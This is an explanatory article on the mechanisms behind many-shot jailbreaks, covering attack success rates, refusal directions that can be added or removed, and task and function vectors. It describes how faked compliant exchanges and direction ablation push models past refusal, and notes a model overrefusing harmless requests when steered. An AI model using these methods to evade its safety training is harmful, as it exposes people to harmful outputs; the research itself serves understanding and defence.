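# Function vectors and task vectors induced by harmful examples in the prompt

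## What are many-shot jailbreaks, and what are the two explanations?

A jailbreak is any way around a model's safety training. A many-shot jailbreak is a prompt that places many invented exchanges, in which an AI assistant answers harmful requests, before a real harmful request. Models usually refuse the real request after only a handful of these exchanges, but the models first tested often answered it after hundreds. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* and measured how it grows with the number of examples. Others had already tried the technique with short prompts, but long ones became practical only in 2023, when the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million.

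A many-shot jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so it must work through how the model processes the prompt. There are two broad explanations. The first is that the model picks up a task from the examples, "answer what is asked", and its internal representation of this task outweighs its tendency to refuse. The second is that the model learns nothing from the examples, and a long prompt leaves a smaller share of the model's processing for whatever triggers refusal.

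Both are claims about the parts of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from them and adds the result back on. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

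A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each position by itself. For the vector xᵢ at position i, one layer amounts to two additions:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Each layer adds its output to that of earlier layers, so an early layer's contribution persists until a later layer cancels it. Two contributions that push the output in opposite directions can also be present at once, and the idea of one signal "outweighing" another depends on this.

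Attention heads do the moving. Each attention layer contains many heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs separately. A head working at position i gives every position j up to and including i a score sⱼ, turns the scores into weights, takes the weighted average of the (linearly transformed) vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at i. The softmax rule turns scores into weights:

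wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sᵢ))

The weights are positive and sum to one, so a head can give more weight to one token only by giving less to others. Suppose exp(s) is 100 times larger for one token than for any other. That token gets half the weight when there are 100 other tokens, but only one per cent when there are 9,900. Length alone does not guarantee such a large drop, though. If exp(s) is a million times larger for that token, the 9,900 others get only about one per cent of the weight between them.

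Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what such components do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. No engineer assigned a head to refuse requests or to spot patterns in examples, so researchers have to find out by experiment which parts do these things, usually by changing a part and watching the output.

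### In-context learning and safety training

In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights. For example, if a prompt contains several English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, the model will probably translate that word into French, even without an instruction to translate. Each pair is a demonstration, or shot. In a many-shot jailbreak, each demonstration is a harmful request and a response that complies with it.

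Safety training changes a model's weights. A developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further, commonly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples of good replies, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. The resulting chat model answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones.

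A many-shot prompt therefore creates a conflict between what the model learned in training and what it learns from the prompt. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language account of its research, describes the jailbreak as a special case of in-context learning. Its main evidence is that harmful compliance and performance on harmless tasks both increase with the number of demonstrations, following a power law.

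### The first measurements

Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. In the central test, they put varying numbers of demonstrations before harmful questions from four categories and measured how often the model gave a harmful response. They identified harmful responses with an automatic classifier, which had agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 examples.

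| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The model appeared safe in tests with up to eight demonstrations. The rates of harmful responses rose after that and were still rising at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. At 205 demonstrations, harmful responses were almost twice as common for deception as for violence and hate.

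Two further tests in the same work covered other behaviours. In one, the models answered yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all adopt the malign answers. In the other, the questions were harmless and the demonstrated replies were insults. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after only around eight demonstrations, and more than 90% of the time after 256. A separate part of the team, using its own code and a public benchmark of 200 harmful behaviours, got a success rate of 31% on Claude 2.0 with 128 demonstrations.

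These figures are dated, because every model in them is from 2023 and Anthropic had already put some countermeasures in place by the time it published the work in April 2024. The pattern that has lasted, and that needs explaining, is that models almost always refuse after a few demonstrations but often comply after a few hundred.

### The refusal direction

An explanation also needs to account for the refusal behavior that the demonstrations overcome. The most influential account is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. They searched for a direction in the residual stream that controls refusal in each of 13 openly available chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. A direction is a particular combination of the stream's numbers, and an activation (the vector at some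 position and layer) can point along it strongly, weakly or not at all.

The calculation is simple. The team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the few formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, just before the reply begins. At each layer and each of these positions they took the mean activation for the harmful set and subtracted the mean for the harmless set:

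r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This difference in means gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. The team used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose the candidate that best caused refusal when added and best prevented it when removed, while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

The researchers then tested the direction's causal role by adding and removing it. To add it, they added r to the activations at the layer it came from, at every token position. To remove it, they subtracted each activation's component along r, at every layer and position. If r̂ is r scaled to length one, the removal is x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), which leaves the components orthogonal to r̂ unchanged.

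Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction reduced refusals, and the models produced content that a separate safety classifier marked as unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions as well. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The result held across all 13 models, and because it came from interventions, it is stronger evidence than a correlation between activations and refusals would have been. Arditi and colleagues added the safety classifier because their measure of refusal was crude and looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry".

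Later work reports more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds cones of up to five dimensions in activation space in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Typical cosine similarities between these directions are 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. Yet steering a model with any of the 11 produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. "The refusal direction" is therefore best read as shorthand for a small family of related directions. It is still useful because it gives researchers a quantity to track as a prompt gets longer.

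Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent a request's harmfulness along a different direction from refusal. The harmfulness direction shows up at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction shows up a few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that follows. To tell the two apart, they appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". A reader objected that "No" is an answer to the question and hardly counts as a refusal. The researchers conceded that their refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by bringing out the words of a refusal.

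The distinction matters for jailbreaks because an attack can act on either signal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, examined three kinds of jailbreak, none of them many-shot, in Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the model a persona lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high. Rewording the request did the reverse, and disguising it as computer code lowered both. So compliance alone does not show whether the model represented the request as harmful. Many-shot prompts might lower the harmfulness signal, lower the refusal signal, or leave both high and add something that outweighs them.

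### Two hypotheses

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) still called the mechanism of many-shot jailbreaks unexplained, two years after the first measurements. It lists "harmful task induction" and "attention distraction" among the mechanisms researchers have studied for jailbreaks that work through context. The two hypotheses below are roughly these, stated precisely enough to test.

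According to the first explanation, the demonstrations build a compliance task representation. Near the end of the prompt, attention heads average information from the demonstrations. The demonstrations cover different subjects, but the assistant answers in all of them, so the average mostly retains that shared feature. The heads add it to the residual stream as a vector, which would be a special case of the function vectors found for harmless tasks. As demonstrations accumulate, the vector becomes strong or clear enough to affect the reply more than the refusal direction does. It might point partly against the refusal direction and cancel it, or it might leave that direction unchanged and make a compliant opening more likely in some other way.

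A compliance task representation could be general or specific to harmful requests. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) distinguishes a single "comply" dimension, to which harmless and harmful examples of compliance would both contribute, from a narrower belief about whether harmful requests in particular should be answered. A long series of ordinary, harmless exchanges should also weaken refusal under the first account, but not under the second.

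The rival hypothesis is passive dilution. Refusal depends on heads that carry information from the harmful request to the positions where the reply begins. Each head's attention weights sum to one, so every additional token in the prompt can take some weight away from the request. The heads then write a weaker refusal signal, and below some level the model answers, as it would have without safety training. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer a task from the demonstrations. The dilution is "passive" because it depends on the amount of text, regardless of content. If the content of harmful demonstrations drew more attention away from the request than neutral text of the same length would, that would be a kind of distraction rather than passive dilution.

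The simplest way to separate the hypotheses is to replace the demonstrations with unrelated text of the same token length, or with equally long demonstrations in which the assistant refuses. If a compliance task representation is responsible, harmful compliance should fall back towards its level without demonstrations, and refusing demonstrations should make refusal firmer. If passive dilution is responsible, all three prompts should weaken refusal about equally. A second test keeps the original demonstrations and pads the prompt with neutral text. This should increase compliance if dilution is responsible, but on the task hypothesis it should do little, or even reduce compliance by taking attention away from the demonstrations.

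Observations inside the model are harder to interpret because both hypotheses predict a weaker refusal signal. Under dilution, the component along the refusal direction would shrink as the prompt grows and the relevant heads attend less to the final request. A compliance vector that points partly against the refusal direction would shrink the same component. Researchers who find this change therefore still have to determine which heads produced it and what those heads were attending to.

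Interventions can further distinguish the two explanations. If there is a compliance task representation, adding the vector from a many-shot prompt to the residual stream of a prompt that contains only the harmful request should produce compliance. Ablating the heads that build the vector, by switching them off or replacing their outputs with an average, should restore refusal even with all the demonstrations still in place. Under passive dilution, there is no such vector to transfer, and restoring the attention that the request has lost should bring refusal back. One way to do this is to fix the relevant heads' attention weights at the values they have in a short prompt.

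Both explanations could be true. A long prompt could weaken refusal somewhat through its length while the demonstrations push the model towards compliance. Testing neutral text of the same length helps estimate how much each contributes. Length can account for any rise in compliance that the neutral text produces, and the rest of the many-shot effect has to come from the content of the demonstrations.

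## How does a model turn examples into a task representation?

According to the task hypothesis, a model can condense examples into a vector that makes it treat a new input in the same way. Researchers have found such vectors for dozens of harmless tasks. For example, given the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, France → Paris, Egypt →", a capable language model will continue with "Cairo", although the prompt contains neither that word nor "capital". The model has to infer from three demonstrations what the arrow stands for and recall a fact about Egypt that it learned in training.

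### Induction heads

The earliest detailed explanation was copying. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the vector at "Tokyo" also encodes that an arrow came before it. The later head is the induction head. At the final arrow, it attends strongly to the positions that follow an arrow ("Tokyo", "Santiago" and "Paris"), and its output makes those words more probable. The general rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B], for any tokens A and B.

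To identify induction heads, the team ran models on a sequence of random tokens repeated in the same order, where knowledge from training doesn't help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time, and its output makes that token more probable.

"Cairo" isn't in the prompt, so literal copying can't produce it and would only make three wrong capitals more likely. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that induction heads also do a "fuzzy" version of copying, in which an earlier pair only has to resemble the current one. They presented six lines of evidence, from 34 transformers, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. Switching these heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning abruptly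 improved. The team acknowledged that the evidence for large models was only correlational.

They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model can improve on that measure by predicting repeated names or phrases, which is a different ability from identifying what a set of demonstrations has in common.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model first summarises the demonstrations and then applies the summary. They wrote the idea as an equation:

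T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here T is the whole model, S is the set of demonstrations and x is the new input, such as "Egypt". The function A turns the demonstrations into a vector θ = A(S) without using x, and f then applies θ to x without using S again. A transformer doesn't have to work like this. Attention gives every layer access to both the demonstrations and the input, so θ could depend on "Egypt", and later layers could still read the demonstrations directly.

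The experiment blocks both routes. The model first processes the demonstrations followed by a dummy input, such as "Peru →". The researchers save the residual stream at that last arrow after some middle layer L as the task vector θ, which can't contain anything about Egypt. Next they run the model on "Egypt →" alone and overwrite the arrow's state at layer L with θ. The later layers have no demonstrations to attend to, so if the model still answers "Cairo", θ must encode the task.

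Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks, including country to capital, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without demonstrations or a vector, the models reached only 10–20%. The best layer for the transfer was at a similar intermediate depth in all seven models.

The researchers could partly interpret the vectors by converting them into word probabilities, as a model does with its final layer's output. For the task of naming a country's capital, the top ten words in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model included "capital", "cities", "Paris" and "Madrid". Vectors from different demonstrations of the same task were closer together than vectors from different tasks.

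In another test, the researchers demonstrated one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another. When the demonstrations gave the next letter of the alphabet (a → b) and the vector was for capital letters (a → A), the model capitalised 77% of the time. When the demonstrations gave the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, it used the "-ing" form 95% of the time. A single vector at one position can therefore override the task demonstrated in the prompt. In a many-shot jailbreak, the vector would have to override a tendency learned in training, which may be harder.

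A task vector in this sense is the full state of the residual stream at one position. It therefore includes any other information held there, and it doesn't show which components wrote the task information. Hendel and colleagues left open how the model forms the vector.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to particular attention heads. Their method compares good prompts with spoiled ones. A good prompt for task t has N correct pairs and a new input:

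p = [(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), x_q]

A spoiled prompt p̃ has the same inputs with the answers shuffled, for example "Japan → Paris, Chile → Tokyo, France → Santiago, Egypt →". It keeps the arrows and city names, but the pairs no longer follow a rule.

First, the researchers run the model on many good prompts for the task and average the output of each head a at the last token:

ā(t) = (1/|P_t|) Σ a(p), summed over the prompts p in P_t

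Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to one prompt, such as the fact that the last country was Egypt. Then they run the model on a spoiled prompt, replace the output of one head with its average from the good prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer y_q rises. They call this the causal indirect effect:

CIE(a | p̃) = P(y_q | p̃, with a replaced by ā(t)) − P(y_q | p̃)

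If "Cairo" had a probability of 0.05 after the shuffled list and 0.08 once one head had its average output back, that head would score 0.03 on that prompt. The average of these scores over all tasks and spoiled prompts gives each head one overall score, the average indirect effect or AIE. The highest-scoring heads form the set A (the letter now stands for a set of heads), and the function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

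v_t = Σ ā(t), summed over the heads a in A

The same heads are used for every task, but their average outputs differ by task. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, ten of the 448 heads were enough. The team used 20 heads for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 for the 70-billion-parameter version. These function-vector heads are mostly in the early-middle layers. At the last token, they attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, here "Tokyo", "Santiago" and "Paris".

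To test the vectors, Todd and colleagues added v_t to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including naming a country's capital.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6B | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20B | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
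| Llama 2, 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only inputs that the model answers correctly after ten good demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Selecting heads worked better than using the whole hidden state, whose average, added in the same way, got GPT-J to only 9.5% without examples. On 34 other tasks, function vectors got GPT-J to 46.1% and the largest Llama 2 to 74.2%.

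The shuffled column also shows how much examples with wrong answers help a model. GPT-J scored 39.1% with them and 5.5% with no examples. Wrong capitals still show that the answer should be a capital, which can be enough for the model to do a familiar task.

The vectors also worked outside lists. GPT-J rarely produced an antonym after an ordinary phrase that introduces a word's meaning, but with the antonym vector it did so in about half to two thirds of cases. Adding a vector in late layers had little effect. Todd and colleagues think this suggests that the vector triggers further computation in later layers and does not simply make certain words more likely. They also found that a vector often encodes the vocabulary of the possible answers, but a vector rebuilt from this vocabulary alone didn't fully reproduce the effect.

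Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) chose the heads differently in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They estimated what each head would contribute if it distributed its attention as it does on average across a large body of text, then picked the heads whose actual output on task prompts differed most from that estimate. These differences, averaged over a task, worked as function vectors about as well as the vectors from the causal method. This makes it less likely that function vectors are a by-product of the shuffled prompts.

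### Which heads does accuracy depend on?

Induction heads and function-vector heads attend to mostly the same positions, and each is a candidate for the mechanism of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It gives every head two scores. The induction score is the share of a head's attention, on a repeated random sequence, that goes to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The function-vector score is the head's causal effect, as defined by Todd and colleagues, averaged over tasks.

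Few heads scored high for both induction and function vectors. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap at all, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still related. In most models, a typical function-vector head was at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Function-vector heads tended to be slightly deeper in the network than induction heads.

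This correlation can make ablation results misleading. If accuracy falls when a researcher switches off the top induction heads, the cause may be the few that also carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt first ablated heads chosen by score alone, replacing each head's output with its average across tasks. Removing function-vector heads did the most damage, but removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random ones. They then repeated the test without the overlap, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

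With that control, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. Accuracy was the share of correct answers after ten demonstrations, averaged over 19 tasks that were not used to choose the heads. On the older measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters. The two measures capture different abilities, which explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues.

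The gap between the two ablations widened with model size, in a sample that stops at 7 billion parameters. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating function-vector heads affected accuracy about as much as ablating induction heads, but in the larger models it had a clearly greater effect. The function-vector scores themselves showed no clear trend with size, which could matter for whether larger models are easier to jailbreak with many examples. The scores were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and very low in Llama 2. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the width of each head relative to the size of the model partly explains this.

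Yin and Steinhardt tracked both kinds of head in seven Pythia models over 143,000 training steps. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end. Many heads that finished as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined, and no head changed in the opposite direction. One interpretation is that learning to copy helps heads develop the more abstract mechanism, but this doesn't account for function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. Another is that these heads do both jobs, so their induction scores fall as their attention spreads. That is hard to reconcile with the ablations, in which function-vector heads with little induction behaviour turned out to be important.

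Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention Head*, describe the role left for induction heads by splitting in-context learning into recognising which answers are possible and choosing the right one. In the running example, the first means expecting some capital city and the second means answering "Cairo". They worked with classification tasks, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, and scored each head on both abilities. The top 10% of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20% of heads for recognising the possible answers but only the top 50% for choosing among them. Yang and colleagues think this reconciles reports that induction heads find correct labels with reports of "false induction heads" that mislead the model.

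Some heads that respond to the task suppress the correct answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on two kinds of puzzle in which a hidden rule labels a pair of digits A or B, for instance A if their sum is above 7. Each puzzle came with four demonstrations. Wang selected heads whose output depended on the demonstrated labels, then tested each one's effect on the answer. "Writers" supported the correct label, and about half as many "cancellers" suppressed it.

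Switching off the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across all six combinations of model and puzzle, while switching off the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In one combination, removing both groups left the average preference for the correct label unchanged because their effects offset each other. The models were small and not good at these puzzles (the best-documented gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, with two possible answers), and the benefit was less consistent when Wang replaced the cancellers' output with its average instead of zero. A head's role also depended on the task. One group of heads that acted as cancellers in the puzzles supported correct answers on the antonym task but suppressed them on the country-to-capital task. If ablating a whole set of function-vector heads changes little, the set may therefore still have two large effects that offset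 each other.

### How do the examples combine?

Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which hides how the demonstrations in any one prompt contribute. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the function vector of a single prompt and broke it down by demonstration. They used Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for their main results and repeated the work on other models, with prompts of three, five and ten demonstrations.

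To get the contribution of one example, they blocked attention so that the last token could read only that example and the new input. The summed output of the function-vector heads under this restriction is the example's own vector, vᵢ. Then they fitted the vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each position in the list has one weight, and the weights are the same for all prompts in a batch, so the fit can't adapt to individual prompts. The fit was still close, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 between the real vector and the weighted sum, which accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance. When inserted into prompts without examples, the rebuilt vectors recovered most of the effect of the real ones. In the running example, the vector at the last arrow is therefore roughly a blend of the vectors that "Japan → Tokyo", "Chile → Santiago" and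 "France → Paris" would each have produced alone.

A blend of this kind gets cleaner as examples accumulate. Suppose every example's vector is a shared task component t plus an individual component eᵢ, and that the individual components are unrelated to one another and have typical size σ. With equal weights of 1/n, the blend is

v = t + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

and the leftover individual part has a typical size of σ/√n. Four examples halve it, and a hundred reduce it to a tenth. The shared part stays as it was. This is an idealisation, since real examples differ in weight and resemble each other in irrelevant ways, such as all being short or all coming from one continent. Whatever they all share will survive the averaging, whether or not it belongs to the intended task.

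Measurements in two papers are consistent with this account. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning for Robust Measure of LLM Prediction* (2026) compares function vectors from neighbouring numbers of examples, between 4 and 10, in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their cosine similarity approached 1 as examples were added. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because the tenth example added to an average can shift it less than the fifth example can. *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) uses prompts with 10 to 100 examples of tasks about order and divisibility. Task vectors from prompts with up to 30 examples formed fairly separate clusters, and those from longer prompts converged. This pattern appeared in a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances.

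Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested whether task vectors work better when they come from longer prompts. In Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, they took vectors from prompts with up to 32 demonstrations and inserted them into prompts with none. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from more demonstrations restored more accuracy. With more demonstrations, the vectors tended to get shorter and they varied less, so the improvement in Gemma 3 seems to come from a clearer direction rather than a larger vector. In some Qwen3 models, the vectors instead grew longer and more varied. These vectors are complete hidden states, so their length reflects everything at that position as well as the task.

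On ordinary tasks like country to capital, Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads gave more attention to recent examples in the prompt, especially when they prevented the examples from exchanging information. In the intact model, each example's representation can draw on the ones before it. With ten examples, this shifted some attention back to the earlier ones, making the overall distribution close to even.

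The content of the examples matters when some of them are ambiguous. "Singapore → Singapore" fits both "name the capital" and "repeat the word", whereas "France → Paris" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues built prompts with about two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one. In a task that turned verbs into the past tense, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. Those three received 61% of the attention on examples in the intact model, but 32%, hardly more than an even share, when the examples couldn't exchange information.

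The preference comes from how heads compute their attention scores. A head derives a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from every position it can read, and the score depends on how well the two match. It also derives a "value" vector from each of those positions, containing the information it carries over. When Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with keys of unambiguous ones from other prompts, the preference disappeared. They also let the examples influence each other only through queries and keys, or only through values. Influence through queries and keys improved the function vector more, and more consistently, than influence through values, which helped in some cases and did harm in others.

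For most ambiguous tasks, the examples themselves determined which of them received the most attention. Replacing them with examples from an unrelated task disturbed the preference for clear examples, while replacing the new input mainly lowered the total attention to the examples. Capitalisation was an exception, because the new input helped determine which examples were informative.

If these results hold for harmful demonstrations, the vector would reflect what the examples have in common, with extra weight on those that reveal the task most clearly. But Wang and colleagues tested longer prompts on only two tasks and with at most 20 examples, where the additive pattern was still evident. Many-shot jailbreaks can use hundreds of examples, and attention may not stay close to even, or the weights stable, over a list ten times longer than the longest they tested.

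### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

The tasks in these experiments are far simpler than answering a harmful request. Hendel and colleagues used only single-token answers, and most of the function-vector tests ask for a word or a short phrase. Li and colleagues tried longer outputs, such as three antonyms in a row, and found that an inserted vector's effect often faded after the first answer. It faded most when the demonstrations combined different tasks, such as an antonym followed by a translation. In those cases, the vector usually captured only the first task, and representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers.

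A harmful reply can run to hundreds of words, so a vector that affects only the opening would leave much of the reply unexplained. The fading of the vector's effect is less of a problem in a real many-shot prompt, where the demonstrations remain and the attention heads can attend to them again at every new token. The transfer experiments remove the demonstrations, so the heads can't do this.

It also matters which token the vector is taken from. Li and colleagues wrote each demonstration as a question marked "Q:" and an answer marked "A:", and took the hidden state at every formatting token. Only the colon directly before the answer reliably gave a vector that transferred the task. States from the other formatting tokens mostly had almost no effect, but a simple classifier could identify the task from nearly any formatting token once the model had processed a full example. A model can thus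 contain information about which task it is at positions where that information doesn't cause the model to perform the task. In a search for a compliance task representation, showing that a classifier can tell a many-shot prompt from an ordinary one by its activations is therefore not enough alone to show that those activations cause compliance.

Some tasks don't fit into one vector. Two of Li and colleagues' 14 simple tasks involved counting, such as counting how many of three listed words are fruits. The models got much better at counting with more examples, but vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy in every Gemma 3 model.

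Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a reason why task vectors fail on another class of tasks. They conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from the original ones. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, a single demonstration can teach the model only a rank-one matrix, W = abᵀ, which turns every input into a multiple of the vector a.

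A rank-one matrix W, whose outputs are all multiples of a single vector a, is too limited for a task that runs in both directions, like a list that mixes "France → Paris" with "Tokyo → Japan". It would have to satisfy y = Wx and x = Wy for each pair (x, y), so x and y would both be multiples of a. Then y = cx and x = cy for some number c, so c² = 1 and y can only be x or −x. Copying a word fits the first case, and antonyms come close to the second.

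Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with ten demonstrations. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary in-context learning, then with a task vector.

| Task | One direction | Reverse direction | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100%, 91% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 55% |
| English to Italian | 84%, 78% | 82%, 74% | 70%, 47% |
| Singular to plural | 88%, 78% | 94%, 89% | 76%, 51% |

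The vectors did well in each direction separately but poorly on the mixture, where in-context learning often still worked. Performance on antonyms stayed high, at 83% and 73%, as the argument predicts. The proof applies to the simplified network, and extending it to real models depends on this match in behaviour. The restriction may not matter much for harmful requests, since "answer what is asked" doesn't require switching between opposite mappings. But the results show that a model can learn from its prompt in ways that a single transferred vector doesn't capture. If a vector from a many-shot jailbreak failed to produce compliance, that would be evidence against a compact task representation for compliance, but not against the broader idea that the model learns from the demonstrations.

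A negative result from ablating only the function-vector heads would also be inconclusive, because other heads might still supply task information. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies "lexical task heads" in an instruction-following Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. These heads also generate task representations, but they overlap little with the model's top 20 function-vector heads.

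### Instructions and examples

A prompt can also state the task outright, as in "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended Todd and colleagues' method to such prompts. They replaced the shuffled examples with uninformative text of similar length and probability, and looked for the heads that restored the right answer. In the best models, the resulting instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%.

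The two ways of setting a task relied on mostly different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each, only 4 were shared in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector rather than from extra information.

The comparison also covered base models, which have only learned to predict text, and versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. This matters for jailbreaks because most work on task and function vectors uses base models, which have not been trained to refuse. Instruction vectors were much more effective after the further training. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released the intermediate versions, the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between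 replies.

The heads that respond to demonstrations showed no comparable change. The further training did not change how many of them were also instruction heads, and it did not make the activations of those shared heads more alike. Davidson and colleagues infer that this training adds a new way of inferring tasks from instructions and leaves the older way, from demonstrations, largely unchanged. Their evidence is indirect and comes from harmless tasks in small models. If their conclusion holds more widely, a chat model that has learned to refuse still has the mechanism it had before safety training for inferring tasks from examples.

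## How could harmful examples build a task representation that outweighs refusal?

If safety training leaves the older mechanism for inferring tasks from examples in place, harmful demonstrations could trigger it too. In an appendix to their paper, Anil and colleagues outline how, using a toy model of learning from many examples. It has three stages:

1. In the early layers, information about each demonstration collects at a token at its end.
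2. In a middle layer, one attention head attends equally to all these end tokens and writes their average to a token in the final question.
3. The remaining layers combine this average with the question and produce the answer.

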